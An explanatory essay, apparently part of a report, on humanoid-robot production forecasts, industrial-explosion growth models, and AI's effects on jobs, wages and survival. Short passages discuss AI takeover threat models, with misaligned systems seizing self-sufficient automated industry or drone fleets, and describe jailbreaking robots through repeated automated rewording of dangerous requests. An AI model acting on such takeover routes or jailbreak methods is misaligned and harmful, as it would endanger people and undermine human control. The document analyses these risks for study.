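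Epoch also imagined a sudden jump in demand at the end of 2027, when robots become able to do most manual work. It looked at how earlier emergencies affected production. American tank output was already growing 2.6-fold a year when the Second World War raised the rate to 4.5-fold. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had a smaller effect on the production of small attack drones. Applying similar speed-ups to humanoid production gives 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030.

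Epoch's estimate was lower once it allowed for gearboxes and factory construction. It considers production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Epoch assumes that people run the whole expansion, but robots that could help build more robots would eventually speed it up.

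Even at 10 million robots a year, it would take some time to match the tens of millions of workers that AI now depends on, assuming one robot could replace one worker. By the lower counts, roughly 40,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 and the first half of 2026, and few of them could replace anyone. At present numbers, AI is therefore not close to being self-sufficient, though production could change a lot within five years.

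Companies built 16 million drones in 2025, and Epoch thinks production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 after a jump in demand, partly because small workshops can assemble them. Drones can carry bombs but can't do jobs like repairing a power station. An AI system trying to seize control might therefore have enough machines to threaten people long before it had enough to replace them.

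### Accidents, attacks and power

Robots can do harm without any such plan. Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and most of these risks have little to do with human survival.

| Risk | Example | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Robots caught in a jam run people over while freeing themselves | Safety at work and at home |
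| Deliberate harm | Someone tricks a robot into setting off explosives | Safety, and survival if an attacker controls enough robots |
| Surveillance | A household robot reports its owner's movements to the government | Privacy and political freedom |
| Misinformation | A robot repeats its maker's propaganda while folding the laundry | Public knowledge |
| Job displacement and inequality | The owners of robot fleets grow rich while other people lose work | Income |
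| Concentration of power | Robots help a small group carry out a coup | Political control, and survival if the loss is permanent |
| Bias and unclear liability | A robot surgeon removes a healthy organ and nobody knows who should pay | Fair treatment and safety |

Accidents are the main safety concern at work. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. A robot may also lack common sense and, for example, put a full glass of milk on a sloping table. Training in simulation adds to the problem, because a real warehouse never quite matches the virtual one. Such accidents could kill many people over the years, but they don't threaten human survival, because each one stays local and engineers can learn from it.

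Deliberate harm can grow much larger, because the same trick may work on every robot that runs the same model. Researchers have already shown that people can *jailbreak* robots, or get round their safety rules by wording a request carefully. Google DeepMind recently published a test with hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. Its general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model, according to 凤凰网科技. But an attacker can keep rewording a request. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to succeed, and a computer program could make those very quickly.

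Concentration of power is the listed risk most directly related to permanent disempowerment. Perlo and colleagues argue that employers with robots will depend less on human workers and so have less reason to respond to their needs. They also warn that robots could eventually help someone carry out a coup. Today, a general who wants to seize the capital needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse to fire on their neighbours.

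## How fast could machines multiply once they can do physical work?

Epoch AI's production estimates assume that people build and run the robot factories. If robots could do that work, each batch could help build the factories that make the next, larger batch. This could lead to an *industrial explosion*, meaning very fast growth in physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour.

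A normal economy can't grow like this because it can't manufacture workers. A bakery with one baker won't bake twice as much bread if it buys a second oven, but it probably will if it also hires a second baker. Economists call this *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling all the inputs roughly doubles the output. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Epoch AI added a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 to a standard growth model and found that the economy would grow by 30% a year. At that rate, it would double about every 2.6 years.

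Machines could multiply as a group, without any single robot copying itself. Some machines would make parts for others, which would make parts for others still, until the whole collection of factories had produced a second collection. This is less dramatic than the robot species Bill Joy imagined, but the factories could multiply in the same way.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

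| Stage | What does the physical work | Speed | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | One rise in output of about tenfold | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
| Autonomous factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling about once a year at first | Output of today's factories, and the price of a robot |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines, eventually built atom by atom | Doubling in days or weeks | Falling costs in other industries, and how fast small animals breed |

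The tenfold rise comes from three guesses. AI instructions might roughly double each worker's productivity, and better planning might roughly triple each firm's. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office work. Multiplying the three estimates gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

Forethought's estimate of a threefold gain for every firm looks high. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), examined productivity differences between factories in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between factories, because the rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement error. He and Forethought use different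 measures, but his figures are hard to reconcile with a threefold gain for every firm.

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates for the second stage. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had turned all that value into more buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think good AI management could make this two to four times faster, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

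Their other estimate starts with a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the number of robots can't double in five months unless somebody builds new factories within weeks. Allowing for construction raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI planning and design lowers it to about one year.

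The two estimates agree only after large and fairly loose adjustments, so history is a better reason to take them seriously. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high, with people doing the work. However, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

In the third stage, growth itself speeds up because practice makes robots cheaper to build. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings. If the first three take a year each, the next three take half a year each, and so on, then the total time is

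3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

If the acceleration continued, there would be infinitely many robots after six years, so something has to stop it. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a speed limit, because small things are quicker to build than large ones. Rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions, and fruit fly populations in days. This shows that a body with a brain can copy itself very quickly, but these animals don't need to build anything like a chip factory to reproduce. The third stage is too speculative to rely on much, but even the second would be fast enough to matter for human survival.

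### What an input-output table can tell us

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asked how fast a fully automated economy could grow using only 2017 production methods. He assumed that AI could do all the work people do at a competitive cost and that nobody invented anything else.

His data come from *input-output tables*, which list what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting might show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government still surveys industries for these tables every five years, and the most recent full tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

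The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy can sustain. A simple example has two industries, a metalworks and a machine shop, and 100 identical machines that can work in either. In a year, a machine can produce 20 tonnes of metal in the metalworks or build two new machines in the machine shop, using 10 tonnes of metal for each.

- With 50 machines in each place, the metalworks produces 1,000 tonnes, exactly enough for the machine shop to build 100 new machines. The economy doubles in a year.
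- With 80 in the metalworks and 20 in the machine shop, there is plenty of metal, but the shop can build only 40 new machines.
- With 20 in the metalworks and 80 in the machine shop, the metal runs out after 40 new machines.

An even split gives the fastest growth, and if the economy also splits its new machines evenly, it can keep doubling every year. If people kept half of the new machines for their own use, the economy would grow by 50% a year and take about 20 months to double. If every machine needed an operator and there were only 100 operators, the second hundred machines would stand idle. Rich countries are in roughly that position today, which helps explain why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce instead of building more factories.

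Binder did this for 402 industries. For each dollar of an industry's output, he worked out the goods it uses up (*A*), the worn-out buildings and equipment it has to replace (*D*), and the buildings and equipment it needs in the first place (*B*). If *x* is the output of every industry and *g* is the growth rate, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

In this model, everything the economy makes goes into making other goods, replacing what has worn out, or adding new capacity, with nothing left over for people. Von Neumann's method finds the growth rate and mix of industries at which output equals these uses.

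Replacing workers adds to the costs. In Binder's model, each industry buys $30,000 robots for its physical work and computing for all its work. He bases the amount of computing on Carlsmith's estimate of what it takes to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers. The plausible range for the estimate spans a factor of ten thousand, so the computing requirement is one of the least certain numbers in the model.

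Binder's series gives the growth rates behind these doubling times. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it and adds another.

| What the model includes | Doubling time at today's factory hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Paying for robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
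| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Doubling "about once a year" therefore describes an economy that reinvests everything. Consumption makes the biggest difference in the table, and we can't tell from the production data how much people would consume. Countries in an arms race might save nearly everything, while people who expected a disaster might see little point in saving.

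Binder found similar results for other rich countries using a coarser version of the calculation, with an average doubling time of 1.3 years and 1.8 years for Germany. American methods from 1947 would allow faster growth than those of 2017, because factories in 1947 used more workers and less machinery to make a tonne of steel. Cheap robot labour would make some of those old methods attractive again. Binder gets a doubling time of four to eight months by combining old methods with savings such as getting rid of offices.

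In an economy built for growth, machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with 1% today. That shift would take time. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. He also expects investors to compete for builders and machinery at the start, so factories might well employ more people, and employment figures could look very healthy in the early years of an industrial explosion.

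### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder uses a simple sum to show why investors would want robots. A robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour, and works around the clock, does 24 × $30 = $720 worth of work a day. If it costs $30,000, it pays for itself in

30,000 ÷ 720 ≈ 42 days, or six weeks.

The calculation leaves out installation, repairs, electricity and the computing that controls the robot. Electricity hardly matters, because a robot would draw only about a kilowatt, but repairs could matter a lot. Binder also assumes that the robot does as much in an hour as a person, and that its owner has useful work for it day and night. If it worked at half a person's speed and spent half its time out of order, the six weeks would become 24. The value of its work would also fall as robots spread, since nobody will pay $30 an hour for work that millions of machines can do for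 less.

The cost of new factories is missing too. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a robot's price today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because owners may spread that cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, owners would have to spread it over about one year, so the factory's share of each robot's price would be about ten times higher.

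Binder's growth estimate is better supported than the six-week calculation because his full model includes the costs of factories, computing and power. According to the first part of his series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is a significant difference, although Binder says such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Doubling every 2.1 years would still be faster than any large economy has ever grown.

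### What could slow it down?

Some tasks may turn out to be too hard for machines. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the last task by then. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, are less optimistic about growth because they find that the tasks left to slowly improving human labour hold back total output.

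Binder's arithmetic works if the remaining task is sweeping floors, but much less well if it is adjusting the machines in a chip factory, which a redundant lorry driver can't learn to do in a week. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production could be the main bottleneck. Binder was sceptical because chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but he said he hadn't investigated this in detail. An industry's share of capital doesn't show how hard it is to copy, and input-output tables don't measure the unwritten know-how that Timothy B. Lee worries about.

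Companies may also be slow to adopt the technology. Binder thinks this would cause a delay of a few years, which hardly matters when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He adds that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. But software spreads much more easily than machinery, and delivery robots, for example, still aren't everywhere. A few years' delay would also matter a great deal to a government trying to write safety rules in time.

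Minerals are a less serious constraint than energy. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth very much. Copper is one of the more worrying metals. The ore that miners dig contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the size, they would need more than three times as much equipment for each tonne of copper. But aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical equipment.

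Oil would run short by the time the economy had roughly quadrupled, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder finds that, with factories running day and night, switching to nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.4, and switching to solar panels with four hours of batteries would lengthen it to 1.5. Another reader objected that four hours of batteries is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

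Heat would become a problem later. At one doubling a year, energy use would grow a thousandfold in ten years instead of 49, and that increase could warm the planet by roughly 10°C.

Governments could forbid all this, but Binder doubts that a ban would last long. An automated economy could be built "almost anywhere", and any country that allowed one would become far richer than its neighbours, so he expects that "someone would say yes". He may be right in the long run, but at the start almost nobody could build such an economy alone, because one Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips and Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoid robots. A few governments acting together could probably delay it for years, but they are also the ones with the most to gain from going ahead.

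### Why Acemoglu expects so much less

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2024, expects AI to add very little to growth over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his calculation. He estimates that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of the economy, that companies could profitably automate 23% of those, and that they would save 27% of the labour cost of each. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the value produced. Multiplying these gives

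0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066,

or a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. MIT Sloan reports that this would make the economy about 1.1% larger, or 1.8% at most. In June 2026 Acemoglu was still giving very similar figures, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%, ten times as much. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), annual growth reaches 15% by 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work. The forecasts therefore depend mainly on how much work each economist expects AI to take over.

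Binder criticizes Acemoglu's forecast for essentially freezing AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years, which is a fair objection given what AI systems have learned to do since. But Acemoglu told Fortune that huge productivity gains would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. He and Binder may therefore disagree more about whether fully capable AI is coming soon than about what it would do to an economy. Grilo (2026) makes a similar point in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. He thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

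Some economists who are much more impressed by AI also doubt that growth will explode. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and accept that standard theory allows an economy to double every year. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth would require several things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the goods that machines make, enough buyers and investment, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value, and AI that automates research. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

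One of Binder's readers also wondered about buyers, asking "who is buying a car every other day?" Another reader answered that governments in an arms race could absorb any amount of production. Binder's fast-growing economy mostly makes machines, metal and buildings, so it doesn't need many shoppers. He also measures physical output instead of GDP, because machines would make the prices of goods collapse. Moll and Imas could therefore win their bet while the number of factories, or missiles, grows much faster than GDP.

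### Four times the weapons

Governments paid for Leontief's tables partly to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms. Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that a country with automated industry could make more weapons than any rival, from shells to drones. It would need few workers or soldiers, so a small population would no longer be much of a handicap.

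If two countries start at the same size and both double their output every year, but one starts two years earlier, the leader has

2² = 4 times

the output of the other. The advantage is smaller if growth is slower. With a doubling time of 2.2 years, a two-year lead gives less than twice the output. It would also be smaller at the beginning, because Binder finds that energy production can't double within the first two years of full automation. And a country that starts with a tenth of its rival's industry would still be behind after gaining a fourfold advantage.

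In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build advanced AI but win the industrial race. More weapons would not guarantee victory, since a rival with nuclear missiles could still do terrible damage. But a country that expected to be outgunned four to one in two years might be tempted to attack while it still had a chance.

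Fast growth would also leave less time to correct mistakes. When the number of machines doubles every year, three-quarters of them are less than two years old. If engineers took two years to notice a dangerous fault in the software of new machines, most of the world's machines would have it by then. Laws, inspections and international agreements usually take longer than two years. Davidson and Hadshar add that many routes to AI takeover involve AI gaining control of new physical infrastructure, so building it sooner could bring a takeover sooner.

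An industrial explosion would make it easier for misaligned systems to take over, but it wouldn't by itself make any system misaligned. If people stayed in control, they could use the same factories to build houses and hospitals. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation.

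But the automated industry in his model needs no human labour and no supplies from the rest of the economy. That would make it self-sufficient AI, and misaligned systems that controlled it would not need people.

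## Is job loss by itself a threat to survival?

Job loss might threaten survival even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted, because an industry that could run without people would also stop paying them. The economy of late 2026 is far from running without people. American unemployment was 4.2% in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

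### Jobs that nobody offered

If AI is already affecting employment, the effect is mostly on hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job-market data, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, compared the number of American white-collar jobs with the growth path of 2005 to 2019. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if that growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) adds that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs were predicted by the trend, but employers never added them.

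This comparison can't isolate AI's effect. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. If companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, a count that starts in April 2023 will look bad regardless of AI's effect. RAISE US also exists because its founders expect AI to disrupt work. It has more than $500 million to spend on the problem, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), though its partners include Microsoft and Anthropic, which sell AI.

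*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them.

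A 19% gap is large for those young workers but small for the economy. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a related sample described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19% gap would equal about 1.4% of the jobs in the sample.

### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates are an alternative explanation, and Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) gave them more of the blame. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after allowing for interest rates and remote work, and after leaving out technology firms. The gap was also widest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But the gap shrank when the researchers allowed for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI.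 Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also describes a study in which job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators, not proof of cause.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), by economists at two regional Federal Reserve Banks, found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing jobs any faster.

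Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, tried to separate the effect of AI from that of a generally weak job market. In an ordinary slowdown, people who are nearly always employed and people who are often out of work both leave unemployment more slowly, by similar amounts. Since 2023, exits have slowed more for the nearly-always-employed, mainly in occupations exposed to AI. These workers account for at most about a third of the overall slowdown, and less exposed workers account for roughly half. AI's share must be smaller than a third, since a weak economy would have slowed the exposed workers' exits too. The method also treats exposure as a sign of AI's influence, although something else might have affected the same occupations.

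Several studies find no effect at all.

- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made no difference to this result.
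- Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared Danish workers and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that hadn't. They could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%, but only for the first two years after ChatGPT's launch.
- The Budget Lab at Yale first measured whether the mix of occupations in America had changed unusually since ChatGPT, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains, and found broad stability. Its analysis of October 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

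These results conflict less than they seem to. None of the studies finds large job losses across the whole economy, and an effect confined to a few per cent of workers could easily go unnoticed in a national average. The studies do disagree about young workers, however, and nobody has resolved that disagreement.

Researchers also disagree about pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth had slowed in the occupations that use AI most, especially among the lowest earners, but found no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changed while basic pay held up.

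### Manual work and robots

Manual workers have done rather well so far. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists a September 2026 Wall Street Journal headline, "Americans Without College Degrees Are Having One of the Best Job Markets in Years". This isn't surprising, since few humanoid robots can replace anyone yet. For the same reason, employment figures can't show what useful general-purpose robots would do to jobs.

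In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo studied how industrial robots affected local areas in the United States between 1990 and 2007. One extra robot for every thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. An industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, and job losses from that trouble could then be wrongly blamed on the robots. To avoid this error, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each industry's robot use from robot use in the same industry in Europe. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), studied 17 countries and found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. Robots can therefore hurt one town badly even when people across the country as a whole find other work.

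Those robots were mostly fixed arms that did one job. Perlo and colleagues point out that more capable robots could work as tourist guides or in classrooms, without sleep, sick leave or holidays. Workers who lost car plant jobs to a robot arm could move into jobs like these, but a general-purpose robot might take those too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that firms expect to use robotics and autonomous vehicles more in three years than they do now, and that the gap is relatively large.

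### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

AI's ability to do paid work has changed much faster than employment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. An agent passes a project if judges decide its result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each passed about 21%.

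This makes some of the studies less reassuring. The Danish results cover a period when AI agents would have failed nearly all of these projects, and even the summer that Fairlie and Wu studied ended before the 41.3% result. No employment study yet covers a period when companies had long had access to models this good.

But a pass rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that 41.3% of freelancers lose their work. Suppose a project takes a person 20 hours, and a client tries AI first. Somebody has to spend two hours checking the result, and in the 58.7% of cases where the AI fails, a person does the project from the start. The average human time per project is then

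2 + 0.587 × 20 ≈ 13.7 hours,

a saving of about 31%. If projects became cheaper and clients ordered 46% more of them, freelancers would work as many hours as before. If clients ordered no more, nearly a third of the work would be gone.

A job also includes things the index leaves out. A freelance project arrives with instructions and a clear end, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs doing, persuade a colleague to help and take the blame when something goes wrong. Employers may keep staff for those reasons for quite a while. They could still reduce their workforce by not replacing people who leave, which would fit the evidence on hiring.

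### How automation removes and creates work

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the economy as a list of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. They call this the *displacement effect*.

Two other effects work against it. Cheaper production lets companies sell more and leaves customers with more money, and some of the extra spending goes on tasks that people still do. This is the *productivity effect*, seen in the freelance clients who order more projects. Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming after computers were invented. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect*. Humlum and Vestergaard found some early examples in Denmark, where employers had created new work overseeing AI and fitting it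 into their business.

Whether workers gain depends on the sizes of the three effects. A technology that is only slightly cheaper than a worker can be the worst kind, because it replaces the worker without making anybody much richer. Self-checkout machines may be an example. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in America between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the two nearly cancelled out. They estimate that between 1987 and 2017, before ChatGPT existed, displacement reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%.

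New jobs may also not suit the people who need them. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that America could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations might have to change occupations, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. The growing occupations are mainly in healthcare, construction and management, while office support, retail and transport shrink.

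More AI might not increase unemployment. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (2025) presents a model in which the same economy can settle into very different states. In one, AI more than triples productivity but employment falls by 23% in the long run, with half of the fall in the first five years. In another, AI improves without limit, the economy keeps growing and employment hardly changes. Plausible changes to the model's assumptions can move the economy from one state to the other, so the 23% figure is not a reliable forecast. A fall that large would be terrible, comparable to the Great Depression, but most people would still have jobs.

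### What if machines can do every task?

The reinstatement effect depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks, which would not be true if machines could do every task as well as a person. Higher output would no longer guarantee more work for people either, because a company could produce more by buying more machines.

People might still find jobs, but the cost of a machine would limit their pay. A $30,000 robot, the price in Binder's calculation, that ran day and night for three years would cost

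30,000 ÷ (3 × 365 × 24) ≈ $1.14 an hour,

plus repairs, electricity and computing. If it did as much in an hour as a person, no employer would have much reason to pay a person more than its full hourly cost. A wage of a few dollars an hour is below what it costs to live in most rich countries today.

Wassily Leontief, whose input-output tables Binder used, expected in the early 1980s that people would become less important to production, just as horses had become less important to farming once there were tractors. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after the first railways, and had fallen below two million by 1924. Clark notes that there was always some wage at which those horses could have stayed in work, but it no longer paid for their feed.

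The date of the peak is worrying because steam power increased the demand for horses for most of a century, as they were needed to carry goods to and from railway stations. In 1900, someone could have cited the number of working horses as strong evidence that machines would not replace them.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages depend on the pace of automation relative to investment. While some tasks still require people, investment in machines and buildings can raise wages by making workers more productive. If automation outpaces investment, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks and wages fall. Wages collapse once machines can do every task. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, however, wages may rise forever.

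Wages could fall a long way without anyone starving if food also became cheap, as it might if robots did the farming. The danger is greatest for things machines can't make more of, especially land. Matthew Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025) that if the number of AI workers grows much faster than other resources, each extra worker adds less, and human pay could drop below the cost of staying alive. If farmland then became worth more for solar panels than for wheat, people would have to pay more for food out of falling wages, much as Moravec imagined.

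There are good reasons why wages might not fall that far. As long as computing is scarce, its owners will use it for whatever earns most, and may leave bookkeeping to people even if AI does it better. This protection would weaken as computing became plentiful. Some customers will also pay extra for a human nurse, priest or footballer, but work like this can't support a few billion people.

### Three times richer on half the wages

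Falling wages don't have to make people poor, because wages are only one way of getting a share of what the economy produces. The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital such as factories, data centres and robots. Suppose AI raises output from 100 to 300, measured in real goods, while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages would fall from 60 to 30, while income from capital would rise from 40 to 270.

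| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with a tax of one-ninth on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Capital income kept by owners | 40 | 270 | 240 |
| Payments from the tax to workers | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 30 | 60 |

Society is three times richer, but total wages have halved. If workers need 20 to live, the average wage is enough, though some may earn nothing. If they need 40, the average wage is too low, while owners receive nearly seven times what they had before. A tax of one-ninth on the owners' income would replace the workers' lost wages, assuming it didn't reduce output, and still leave the owners with six times their old income.

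Wider ownership of capital could have the same effect. If workers owned a fifth of the capital from the start, their total income would rise from 68 to 84 without any tax. Alaska already does something like this on a small scale by paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

It may be hard to get owners to agree to share, even though the arithmetic is easy. Perlo and colleagues observe that growing food and building shelter are physical tasks, so whoever controls capable robots would control things that people need to survive. A country whose factories and data centres are all abroad would have an even harder problem, since it can't easily tax them.

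The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks capital's share of American income as one of twelve possible signs that AI is transforming the economy. It rates the share's rise as strong evidence, but finds no evidence in seven of the other signs, including productivity growth. Capital's share has been rising for a long time, so AI can't have caused most of the increase.

Money wouldn't replace everything that people get from work. Grey and Segerie describe the risk that people will be safe and comfortable but have nothing worthwhile left to do. They call this an "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for a purpose in life. Losing that purpose would be serious, but people could survive it.

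### Can unemployment kill everyone?

Losing a job can increase a person's risk of death. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers shrank. Their death rate was 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. For a man who lost his job at 40, this would reduce life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years.

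Job loss can affect a whole population quite differently from an individual. José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux found in *Life and Death during the Great Depression* (2009) that American life expectancy rose by several years between 1930 and 1933, although suicides increased. One reason may be that people had fewer accidents at work and on the roads. The mass unemployment of the Depression didn't reduce average lifespans, let alone threaten human survival.

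The political damage can be much worse. Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, told Boak that AI could cause enough unemployment to "destabilize our country and our democracy". Germany had about six million registered unemployed in early 1932, which helped the Nazis take power. The war they started killed tens of millions of people, but the world's population was still larger in 1950 than in 1940. Unemployment could lead to extinction only by way of another cause, such as a war with far worse weapons or machines that take over the land people live on.

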